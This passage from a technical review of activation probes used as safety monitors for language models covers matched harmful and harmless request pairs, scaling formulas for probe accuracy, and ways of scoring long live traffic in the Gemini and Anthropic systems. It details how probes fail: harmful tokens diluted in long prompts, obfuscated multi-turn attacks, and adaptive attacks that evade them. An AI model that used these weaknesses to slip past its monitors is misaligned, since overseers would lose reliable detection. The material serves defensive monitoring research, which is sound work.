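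In Olmo 3 7B, the category directions remain distinct. At a middle layer, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons form a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech lie farther away, and privacy violations farther still. This arrangement forms early in training and remains recognisable in the final model, although instruction tuning moves privacy and hate speech closer to the general harm direction. A probe trained on violence and financial crime should therefore detect drug requests better than privacy violations. However, the directions share Alpaca as a baseline, which may inflate their similarities. Part of the arrangement is also present in the random initial weights.

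Fomin directly tests probes on categories left out of training, although these are types of attack, not topics such as self-harm. The table shows the percentage of prompts the Llama probe classified correctly when only the dataset under test was left out of training, and when every dataset in its category was left out.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
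| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Injections in external text | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Detection fell sharply only for direct harmful requests. Fomin attributes this to the similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench, the two datasets in that category. Training on either had helped the probe recognise the other, and it lost this benefit when both were removed. For jailbreaks and injections, the probe had gained almost nothing from the other datasets in the same category, perhaps because those datasets differ from one another as much as from everything else. Fomin found that detection rates varied more between datasets in one category than between categories, so a category label is a poor guide to which data a probe needs.

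As of October 2026, nobody appears to have compared cones with half-spaces on a harm category missing from training. The geometry implies that a cone will miss every harmful request that the half-space with the same axis and apex misses, and possibly more. But the cone may also flag fewer safe requests, which would allow the operator to lower the threshold. Whether this would make up for the extra misses depends on where the new category's activations lie, which no one has measured.

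### Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests

In the hardest test, a probe must distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic. For example, a security analyst may want to understand a malicious program during an incident, while an attacker wants to adapt it for use. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request in a similar form. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The main test used 70 pairs.

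Each probe followed Llorente-Saguer's recipe, taking the difference between the mean max-pooled activations for 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a second sample of AdvBench prompts, then left the probe and threshold unchanged. The broad test used other AdvBench prompts and harmless XSTest prompts. The last three columns are counts out of 70.

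| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 |

The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83 to 93% of pairs, but they also blocked between 69 and 99% of the harmless requests. Both can happen because a probe blocks any request that scores above the threshold, even if its harmful partner scores higher. In the following invented example, every harmful request scores 2 points above its partner.

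| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Drugs | 6 | 4 |
| Fraud | 3 | 1 |

The probe scores the harmful request above the harmless one in all three pairs, but the AUROC is only 0.67 because it also compares requests from different pairs. For example, the harmless malware request scores above the harmful drug request. A threshold of 2 catches every harmful request but blocks two of the three harmless ones. A threshold of 8 blocks no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones. No threshold brings the average of the two error rates below one third. The topic affects the score more than the intent does, and a monitor on live traffic scores each request without its partner for comparison.

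Schwarz tested whether a better threshold would help by choosing thresholds on some of the pairs and testing them on the others. The average error rate was still 23 to 33%, so moving the boundary without rotating it could not solve the problem.

The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found false positive rates of 40 to 80% on XSTest. Different training prompts may explain the gap. XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions, so a probe that has learned to flag harmful instructions may let them through because they aren't phrased as instructions. A low false positive rate on XSTest doesn't show that a monitor will allow a security analyst's legitimate requests.

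Curved boundaries fitted to the same 200 prompts did not solve the problem either. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network on the same activations. These classifiers blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression still ranked requests better than the mean difference did, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893.

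The pairs are synthetic, and only one person labelled them. In a later check, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of the labels and classified 93% of the pairs as sharing a topic, but only 72% as having a similar form. Schwarz defined the "wall" in advance by several statistical criteria, including how far the AUROC fell and how much error remained after refitting the threshold. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, and the results for the two Qwen models were mixed.

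### Training on pairs or on more topics

The activations did contain information that could separate the pairs. In three models, Schwarz trained probes directly on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error rate fell to between 4% and 11%. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections.

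This recovery does not show that the probes had learned to recognise intent. A classifier trained on the pairs using only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.955, with an average error rate of 12%, so the harmful and harmless requests evidently still differed in vocabulary. Since language models wrote all the pairs, the same differences could recur in the other collections and help the probes there too.

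The word-based classifiers are also evidence against the strongest version of Wang and colleagues' argument. When Schwarz trained them on AdvBench and Alpaca instead, they scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, almost as well as the probes. On the pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, while the activation probes scored between 0.701 and 0.860. So the probes had learned something about the requests that word counts did not capture.

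Broader training data helped here as well. Schwarz fitted probes to about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none of them from the 70 pairs. One version corrected the mean difference for covariance, and another also used the covariance of the activations. With thresholds set on the same broad collection, the probes caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests in the pairs and blocked 13 to 26% of the harmless ones. This was a large improvement on the original probes, but they still blocked about one legitimate request in five. On the other three collections, the probes caught 56 to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5 to 14% of harmless ones.

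Schwarz also changed the pooling, the layer and the use of the chat template, so the training data may not account for all of the improvement. The covariance correction could matter too. In the invented example, suppose the activations have a second coordinate that depends only on the topic, with a value of 8 for malware, 5 for drugs and 2 for fraud. Subtracting it from the original score leaves 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. The covariance correction can produce this subtraction, as in the earlier example with two correlated coordinates.

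The boundary in that example is still flat, and only its direction has changed. But the probe can learn to ignore the topic only if the training data contains harmless requests on dangerous topics. With AdvBench and Alpaca, dangerous topics appear almost only in the harmful class, so using the topic improves the training score.

No boundary can separate requests that differ only in facts outside the text. For example, two people can send the same request to analyse a piece of malware, one with permission and one without. Identical text produces identical activations, so any probe gives both requests the same score. Schwarz suggests that a system should get such facts from elsewhere, such as verified information about the user's role and authorisation.

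## How probe accuracy changes with model size and number of labels

A probe fitted to one model does not work on another. Most pairs of models have activations with different numbers of coordinates, so a probe's weights cannot be copied between them. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 coordinates, but the two models learned them separately, so copied weights would multiply the wrong quantities. The claim that a probe "generalises across model sizes" therefore usually means that the same method works again after the developer collects new activations and refits the weights.

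### Moving a probe between models

Refitting is not the only option, because a developer can also learn a translation between two activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran two models, A and B, on the same neutral text and fitted a matrix M and an offset c so that

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

A probe with weights w for model A then gives a probe for model B, because

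w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The new weights are Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Fitting M takes no labels.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes for true answers and positive reviews, not harm, between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Measured by AUROC above chance (0.5), the transferred probes did 81 to 91% as well as the target model's own probe. For example, if the target model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, the transferred one would have between 0.82 and 0.86.

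*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) translated activations from Pythia-160M into the activation space of the smaller Pythia-70M, then applied a probe trained on Pythia-70M. This probe was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M, averaged over eight classification datasets. Both models are tiny, and none of the tasks concerned safety.

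The new probe, Mᵀw, is in effect the linear score on B's activations that best predicts A's score on the neutral text, so it tends to repeat the old probe's mistakes. A probe moved from a small model to a large one would gain little from information that only the large model represents. For a safety monitor, refitting is still the better-tested choice.

### Six datasets of matched pairs

A developer who refits a probe for every new model needs to know how good the probe will be and how many labels it will take. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for formulas that predict both.

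On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe reached 0.90 on half of them with just 32 labels, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Wu and Wei therefore built six harder datasets of matched pairs, each with up to a million labelled examples. The two examples in a pair share all their text except the part that decides the label.

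| Dataset | What the probe has to detect | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | The answer, such as which military branch someone served in |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a false claim | The user's claim |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks the policy clause shown with it | The clause |
| General harm | A harmful request | A few words, typically seven |
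| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside a jailbreak template or a simple code | The request |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside an email, web page or tool output | The request |

For the general harm dataset, Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources and wrote a harmless version of each. In one pair, both requests ask which home printer makes passable notes, but the harmful one specifies "twenty pound" notes and the harmless one "stage money". The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets reuse such pairs and put both requests in the same wrapper, so a probe that recognised only the wrapper would do no better than guessing.

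The general harm pairs are not perfectly balanced, even after Wu and Wei corrected the most lopsided words. Among about 523,000 pairs, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 7,377 more pairs than only in the harmless one. Wu and Wei also kept the roughly 5% of pairs that an automatic check flagged as possibly mislabeled.

The experiments used probes fitted to 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, probes were trained on ten dataset sizes, from 32 labels to a million, and every fit was repeated three times. One design was a linear probe on the last token at one layer. The other, CC++, is a streaming probe that reads every layer and scores every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and CC++ has 100,352. Error was measured as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect.

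### How error falls with model size

With a million labels, the streaming probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest. All seven models lie within 0.012 of the curve

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. Here A is 0.15 and α is 0.22, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error would take a model about 23 times as large.

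Wu and Wei treat E(N) as the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of size N, however many labels the probe is trained on.

### How error falls with more labels

A second formula describes how the error approaches the floor as the number of labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The term 0.5 − E(N) is the gap between the error rate of guessing and the floor E(N), and the fraction after it is the share of that gap that remains after training on D labels. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As D grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches E(N). Half the gap remains when D = B/√N, so a larger B means the probe needs more labels. A model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

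For Qwen2.5-7B on the truth dataset, B is 3,400. With N = 7 and 10,000 labels, the calculation is

floor = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098

share still to cover = 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.65) = 0.114

predicted error = 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144

The model's exact size, 7.62 billion parameters, gives a floor of 0.096 and a predicted error of 0.140.

The real probe did worse than the formula predicted. It needed about 16,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15, and it never reached 0.10, even with a million labels. The probe on the 3B model needed only 8,500 labels to reach 0.15. The formula describes a trend across model sizes, and individual models can deviate from it. Over all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the typical deviation was 0.03 and the largest was 0.115.

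The label formula is much less reliable for general harm, the dataset closest to what most safety probes have to do. With the constants fitted to that dataset (A = 0.054, α = 0.412, B = 112), the formula predicts that a probe on the 7B model needs about 700 labels to reach an error of 0.05. The measured number was 19,000, because the error falls more slowly with extra labels than in the formula. Wu and Wei also fitted a version with one more constant, which flattens the curve and raises the prediction to about 16,000. They use this version for the last-token probe but not for the streaming probe, where it improved the fit very little in most of their tests.

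The next table gives the approximate number of labels the streaming probe needed to reach an error of 0.10 (an AUROC of 0.90). A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 15,000 | 8,200 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Truth | – | – | 17,000 | 2,900 |
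| Jailbreak | – | – | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | 410,000 | 220,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |

The number of labels a probe needs depends more on the task than on the size of the model. A probe on the 3B model needed fewer labels for general harm than one on the 72B model needed for truth. Putting the same kind of harmful request inside a jailbreak wrapper raised the number of labels needed on the 72B model from 120 to 20,000.

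### More labels or a larger model

The formulas can also help a team decide whether to collect more labels or use a larger model. In one example, a team has probes on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, trained on at most 10,000 labels each, and wants an error of 0.13 on the truth dataset. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to those probes' results alone. The fit implied that reaching this error would take 14,900 labels with the 7B model or 7,230 with the 14B model.

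Multiplying parameters (in billions) by labels gives a number roughly proportional to the compute needed to run the training examples through the model. This number is about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the formulas predict that the larger model needs less compute. The larger model also did better in the measured results. But the predicted difference was only 6%, and the estimate for the 7B model was too low, because its error was still 0.15 with 16,000 labels.

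A broader test covered 45 choices in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other. The formulas correctly identified the cheaper option in 33 of them. The best of four alternative rules, which is to switch to a larger model once adding labels stops helping, was right in 26.

If human labelling is the main expense, the 14B model is clearly better because it needs half as many labels. But a larger model costs more per request, and a company is unlikely to choose its product's model to suit the probe. Running a larger model only to monitor a smaller one would lose the probe's compute advantage, as in Guan and colleagues' replay test.

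### Differences between model families

The same formulas fit all five families with different constants. The table covers the streaming probe on the truth dataset. The floors at 8B are calculated from the fitted curves. The last column gives the number of labels needed to get halfway from guessing to the floor.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Floor at 8B | Labels to cover half the distance at 8B |
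|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

Probes on a model from a newer family can be as accurate as probes on a much larger, older model. The Qwen3.5 curve gives an error of about 0.055 at nine billion parameters, while the measured error on Qwen2.5-72B was 0.056.

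Some of the rates in the third column are uncertain. When Wu and Wei refitted the size formula to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimate became stable only with about four sizes covering a tenfold range. OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 have fewer sizes over a narrower range, so their slow improvement may partly be chance. The faster rates for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 lie outside the spread Wu and Wei found for similar size ranges of Qwen2.5.

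Probe error also fell as a language model of fixed size was trained further. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error on OLMo-3 7B was 0.286 early in the model's training, 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the released base model.

### Choosing between the two probe designs

The last-token probe does better with few labels and the streaming probe with many. On the truth dataset, with 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-72B was 0.28 higher than the streaming probe's. Wu and Wei used the smaller models to predict that the two probes would perform equally well on Qwen2.5-32B with 9,300 labels. The measured number was 9,100.

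With a million labels, the streaming probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. The choice of probe therefore matters mainly when labels are scarce if the model is large.

Across 200 randomly drawn combinations of model, dataset and label count, the formulas picked the better design, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases. A fixed rule that switches to the streaming probe above 10,000 labels did so in 68%, and always using the streaming probe did so in 61%.

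The choice of layer also matters less in larger models. With 100,000 labels, reading the best layer instead of the last one lowered the last-token probe's error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model and 0.018 on the 72B model. At every size, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model.

### Predicting the next model

For model families with at least four sizes, Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models and predicted the error for the next size up. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the two largest of the smaller models, 54% of the predictions were within 0.02.

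A prediction that is off by 0.02 is far off when the measured error is about 0.06, so relative accuracy is a stricter test. The formula's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases. Neighbouring model sizes often have similar errors, so assuming that the next model would be no better than the last was that accurate in 49% of cases.

At the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02, but across all label counts from 32 to a million, 47% were. The forecasts are therefore least reliable for teams with few labels, which have the most use for them.

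### Where the formulas have been tested

The main results are for base models, while most products use models with further training. In a smaller test on the truth dataset, Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes to all seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the probes' errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those for the base models and fell with model size at a similar rate (α was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the base models). But the equations with the base models' constants overestimated the error at every size and label count, by 0.084 on average. A developer can reuse the form of the equations but has to refit the constants.

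Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether N should be the total number of parameters or the number active at a time. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, of which three billion are active at a time, had an error of 0.044. The formula predicts 0.028 using the total and 0.089 using the active number.

AUROC also does not show how many cases a monitor would miss. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an error of 0.056, the best Qwen2.5 result on the truth dataset, would correspond to catching about 47% of false statements at a 1% false positive rate. Wu and Wei refit their formulas to the miss rate at that false positive rate on four of the six datasets. Typical deviations were between 0.02 and 0.06, so the same kind of curve seems to apply to the miss rate.

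The study built all its test data the same way as its training data. The truth and sycophancy tests are harder than a random split because they use kinds of fact that were absent from training, such as who is married to whom. In the other four datasets, only the pairs or the content are new. The study doesn't show that larger models help as much on an unfamiliar dataset. Fomin's held-out test includes only one pair of models from the same family, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and the larger one's AUROC was only 0.016 higher.

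Both probe designs score activations linearly. Wu and Wei did not test cones or polytopes, but they replaced the last-token probe's linear score with small neural networks on 13 base models. With a million labels on the truth dataset, the networks' average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.004 lower than the linear probe's, so a shortage of labels cannot explain why the curved boundary did not help there.

### Two models from different generations

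With two randomly initialised facets, Uehara and colleagues measured a mean accuracy about 8 percentage points higher on Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct (layer 32) than on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct (layer 28). The models also differ in generation and in the layer probed, so size may not explain the whole gap. The gap varied between categories. With facets initialised from a sparse autoencoder, accuracy rose from 69.4% on the smaller model to 94.9% on the larger for misinformation, but only from 93.3% to 97.5% for self-harm.

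Uehara and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model's capability. They may be right, but the two models also belong to different generations, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from size. Wu and Wei's fitted curves for the truth dataset illustrate the problem. They did not test Qwen2, so Qwen2.5 stands in for it here. The table gives the error each curve predicts.

| | 1.5B | 9B |
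|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.134 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.112 | 0.055 |

The error is 0.079 lower for the newer large model than for the older small one. If we increase the size first and then change the generation, size accounts for 0.043 of the drop and generation for 0.036. If we change the generation first, generation accounts for 0.022 and size for 0.057. Neither split can be calculated from measurements of only the older small model and the newer large one, and those two measurements could be the same even if size had no effect.

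A third model in Uehara and colleagues' comparison of layers also suggests that accuracy doesn't simply rise with model size. The best accuracy on gpt-oss-20b was 88.1%, slightly below the 1.5B model's, although gpt-oss-20b has more than ten times as many parameters. They tried only two of its layers, so another layer may give higher accuracy.

Llorente-Saguer compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, so differences between model generations can't explain the results. Detection improved up to four billion parameters but not from four to nine billion. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have fitted cones or polytopes to several sizes of one model family, so it is unknown whether the choice of shape matters more for small models than for large ones.

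## Running a probe on live traffic

A monitor on live traffic has to make one decision per request, but a probe may score every token separately. Almost all requests are harmless, and some are thousands of times longer than the probe's training examples. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a system in which a probe screens traffic with little compute and a language model checks selected cases.

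### From token scores to one verdict

Let s_j = w·h_j + b be a linear probe's score for token j in a prompt of n tokens. The simplest way to combine the scores is to take their mean,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

which is the same as scoring the average activation. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless tokens score −2, and the monitor flags anything above 0. A prompt of 40 tokens, 20 of them harmful, has a mean of (80 − 40)/40 = 1, so the monitor flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000, the mean is

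(20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.988

A prompt with no harmful tokens scores −2. Real prompts vary by much more than this gap of 0.012, so no threshold would help.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed a moving average in 2025. After each token, the probe updates

m_j = α s_j + (1 − α) m_{j−1}

and the verdict depends on the highest value that m reaches. With α = 0.5, each token counts twice as much as the one before it. In the long prompt, m stays near −2 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 1, 2.5, 3.25 and soon almost 4. The length of the rest of the prompt makes no difference. But a single harmless token with a stray score of 4 also lifts m from −2 to 1, which causes a false alarm. (The Anthropic team passes each score through a sigmoid first. Raw scores keep the arithmetic simple.)

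An attention probe learns a second vector q that decides how much each token counts:

score = Σ_j exp(q·h_j) s_j / Σ_j exp(q·h_j)

Suppose training gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 40-token prompt, the harmful tokens receive 95% of the total weight and the score is 3.7. In the 10,000-token prompt, they receive only 4% and the score falls to −1.8. Each harmful token would need about 250 times the weight of a harmless one to bring that score above 0. Training only on short prompts would do little to push the ratio that high, because a ratio of 20 already works well on them.

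Taking the maximum avoids dilution altogether:

score = max_j s_j

Kramár and colleagues developed a version called MultiMax for Google's Gemini models. A small neural network first transforms each activation h_j into a vector y_j. The probe then has H learned vectors v₁ to v_H, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Different heads can select different tokens. A single high-scoring token is enough to determine a head's output, however long the prompt is, even if that token is harmless.

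A rolling mean is less sensitive to stray tokens. It averages the scores in every window of w neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

score = max_t (s_{t−w+1} + … + s_t) / w

With w = 10, one score of 4 and nine scores of −2 average −1.4, so the monitor raises no alarm. McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention, which gives some tokens in a window more weight than others.

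The table applies each rule to the invented scores, with the harmful tokens next to one another.

| Rule | 40 tokens, 20 harmful | 10,000 tokens, 20 harmful | 10,000 harmless tokens, one stray score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Attention | 3.7 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.4 |

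Stray scores matter more as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the maximum causes a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when any token's score exceeds a threshold, and each token in a harmless prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.05% for a prompt of 500 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, but a threshold that produces few false alarms on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

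### Short training prompts and long live ones

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all but one comparison, they trained the probes only on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. The ordinary long prompts contained a user's coding request and whole code repositories, and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks combined harmful requests with similar code.

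Each probe is the version that did best on validation data out of 100 trained from random starting points. In the table, "flagged" is the percentage of ordinary prompts the probe wrongly flagged, and "missed" is the percentage of attacks it failed to flag.

| Classifier | Short, flagged | Long, flagged | Short, missed | Long, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
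| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Rolling attention | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

The results closely match the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes worked on short prompts but missed nearly all the long attacks. MultiMax caught almost all of them but raised many false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on validation data without any long prompts, so the procedure did not limit false alarms on them.

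Rolling attention largely solved the problem without long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, also found a probe that roughly matched rolling attention. In simulated repeats of the comparison, each did better about half the time.

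The rule for combining tokens mattered much more than the random starting point. Choosing the best of 100 starts on validation data typically reduced the overall test error by 0.3 percentage points, while replacing the linear mean with the best probe design reduced it by 3.9.

That overall error is a weighted average, and the ranking depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues state that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, but the totals in their main table fit a ratio of 25. The linear mean has a lower error than the moving average in that table (6.2% against 8.6%), but the stated weights would reverse the order, with the linear mean at 12.3% and the moving average at 8.5%. They also write that a rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring outperforms all the language models they tested, but its error in the table is 2.50%, higher than that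 of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The stated weights would put it ahead of Pro but not Flash.

Live traffic differed from training data in more than length. Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. On prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to hide their purpose, it missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. It did better than Flash on attacks built with published jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%. It also flagged fewer harmless questions about security, 6.7% compared with 14.1%, although this is still a high rate for the defenders who ask them, much as in Schwarz's matched pairs. It flagged 11% of harmless conversations on the same topics and Flash flagged 20%, but these percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations, so each one changes the rate by 1.6 points.

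A determined attacker can evade probes. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite research arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful requests may be even rarer than the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests but flags 3.3% of harmless ones. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, and the probe produces

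0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alarms

0.033 × 999,900 ≈ 33,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 350 is correct. If the operator blocked every flagged request, they would turn away 33,000 legitimate requests to stop 95 harmful ones.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. It would be hard to confirm that a probe had reached that rate, because a test set of 10,000 harmless prompts would produce only about one false alarm, and many of the studies described so far used far fewer harmless prompts.

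A second classifier can handle the problem with less compute because it only has to read the 33,095 or so flagged requests, about 3.3% of the total. If it confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, 90 correct alarms and 330 false ones remain. About one alarm in five is then correct, which may be few enough alarms for people to review. The 1% has to come from a test on requests that the probe has already flagged. These tend to look more suspicious than ordinary traffic, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary prompts would be too low.

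The second classifier cannot catch harmful requests that the probe misses. In the example, the probe misses five, and the second classifier wrongly dismisses another five that the probe flagged. Operators therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade that does not send every suspicious request to the second stage. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

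- at or below τ₁, the probe passes the request
- between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides
- at or above τ₂, the probe flags the request

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 3, a request that scores −2 passes, one that scores 1 goes to the language model, and one that scores 4 immediately triggers an alarm. A similar rule determines whether Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe computes its higher-order terms.

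The simplest band extends equally far on either side of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues found the two limits separately, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. If false alarms on ordinary traffic are especially harmful, it makes sense to set τ₂ high and let the language model check most of the apparent attacks.

A cascade in which a rolling attention probe passes some requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as Flash, so almost all of the cascade's cost comes from the requests passed to Flash. If those requests are of average length, a cost of 1/50 corresponds to passing on about 2% of the traffic. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8%, which would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything.

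A cascade can be more accurate than either of its classifiers alone when the two make different mistakes. Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and the probe missed 3.0%, so letting the probe decide the cases with extreme scores can prevent some of Flash's errors. Once the cascade reached its best performance, passing more requests to Flash made it worse.

The advantage over Flash is uncertain, because the error bars are wide and most overlap. Kramár and colleagues also traced the curve by varying the thresholds and plotting the results on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied so little, but picking the lowest point on such a curve still favours the cascade slightly. The cost saving is much too large for this to explain.

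### Reusing activations at Anthropic

Anthropic's first system of this kind used two separate language models rather than probes (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer as the main model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Such classifiers are expensive. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

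They tried to reduce this computation by reusing the main model's activations. They checked only prompts, which contain the vast majority of tokens that a deployed model processes. Their training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of questions and 2,500 that people wrote while attacking an earlier system.

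The comparison covered three linear probes:

- one averages the activations of all the tokens
- one uses the same weights but takes the highest moving average of the token scores
- one adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the last token

The researchers also retrained the main model's final layer as a classifier, sharing the earlier layers with the original model. They measured performance by the area under the detection curve for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, using a logarithmic scale so that low rates counted more than in an ordinary AUROC. They compared each method with language models of different sizes trained for the same task.

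| Method | Cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below a text classifier that costs 0.6% |
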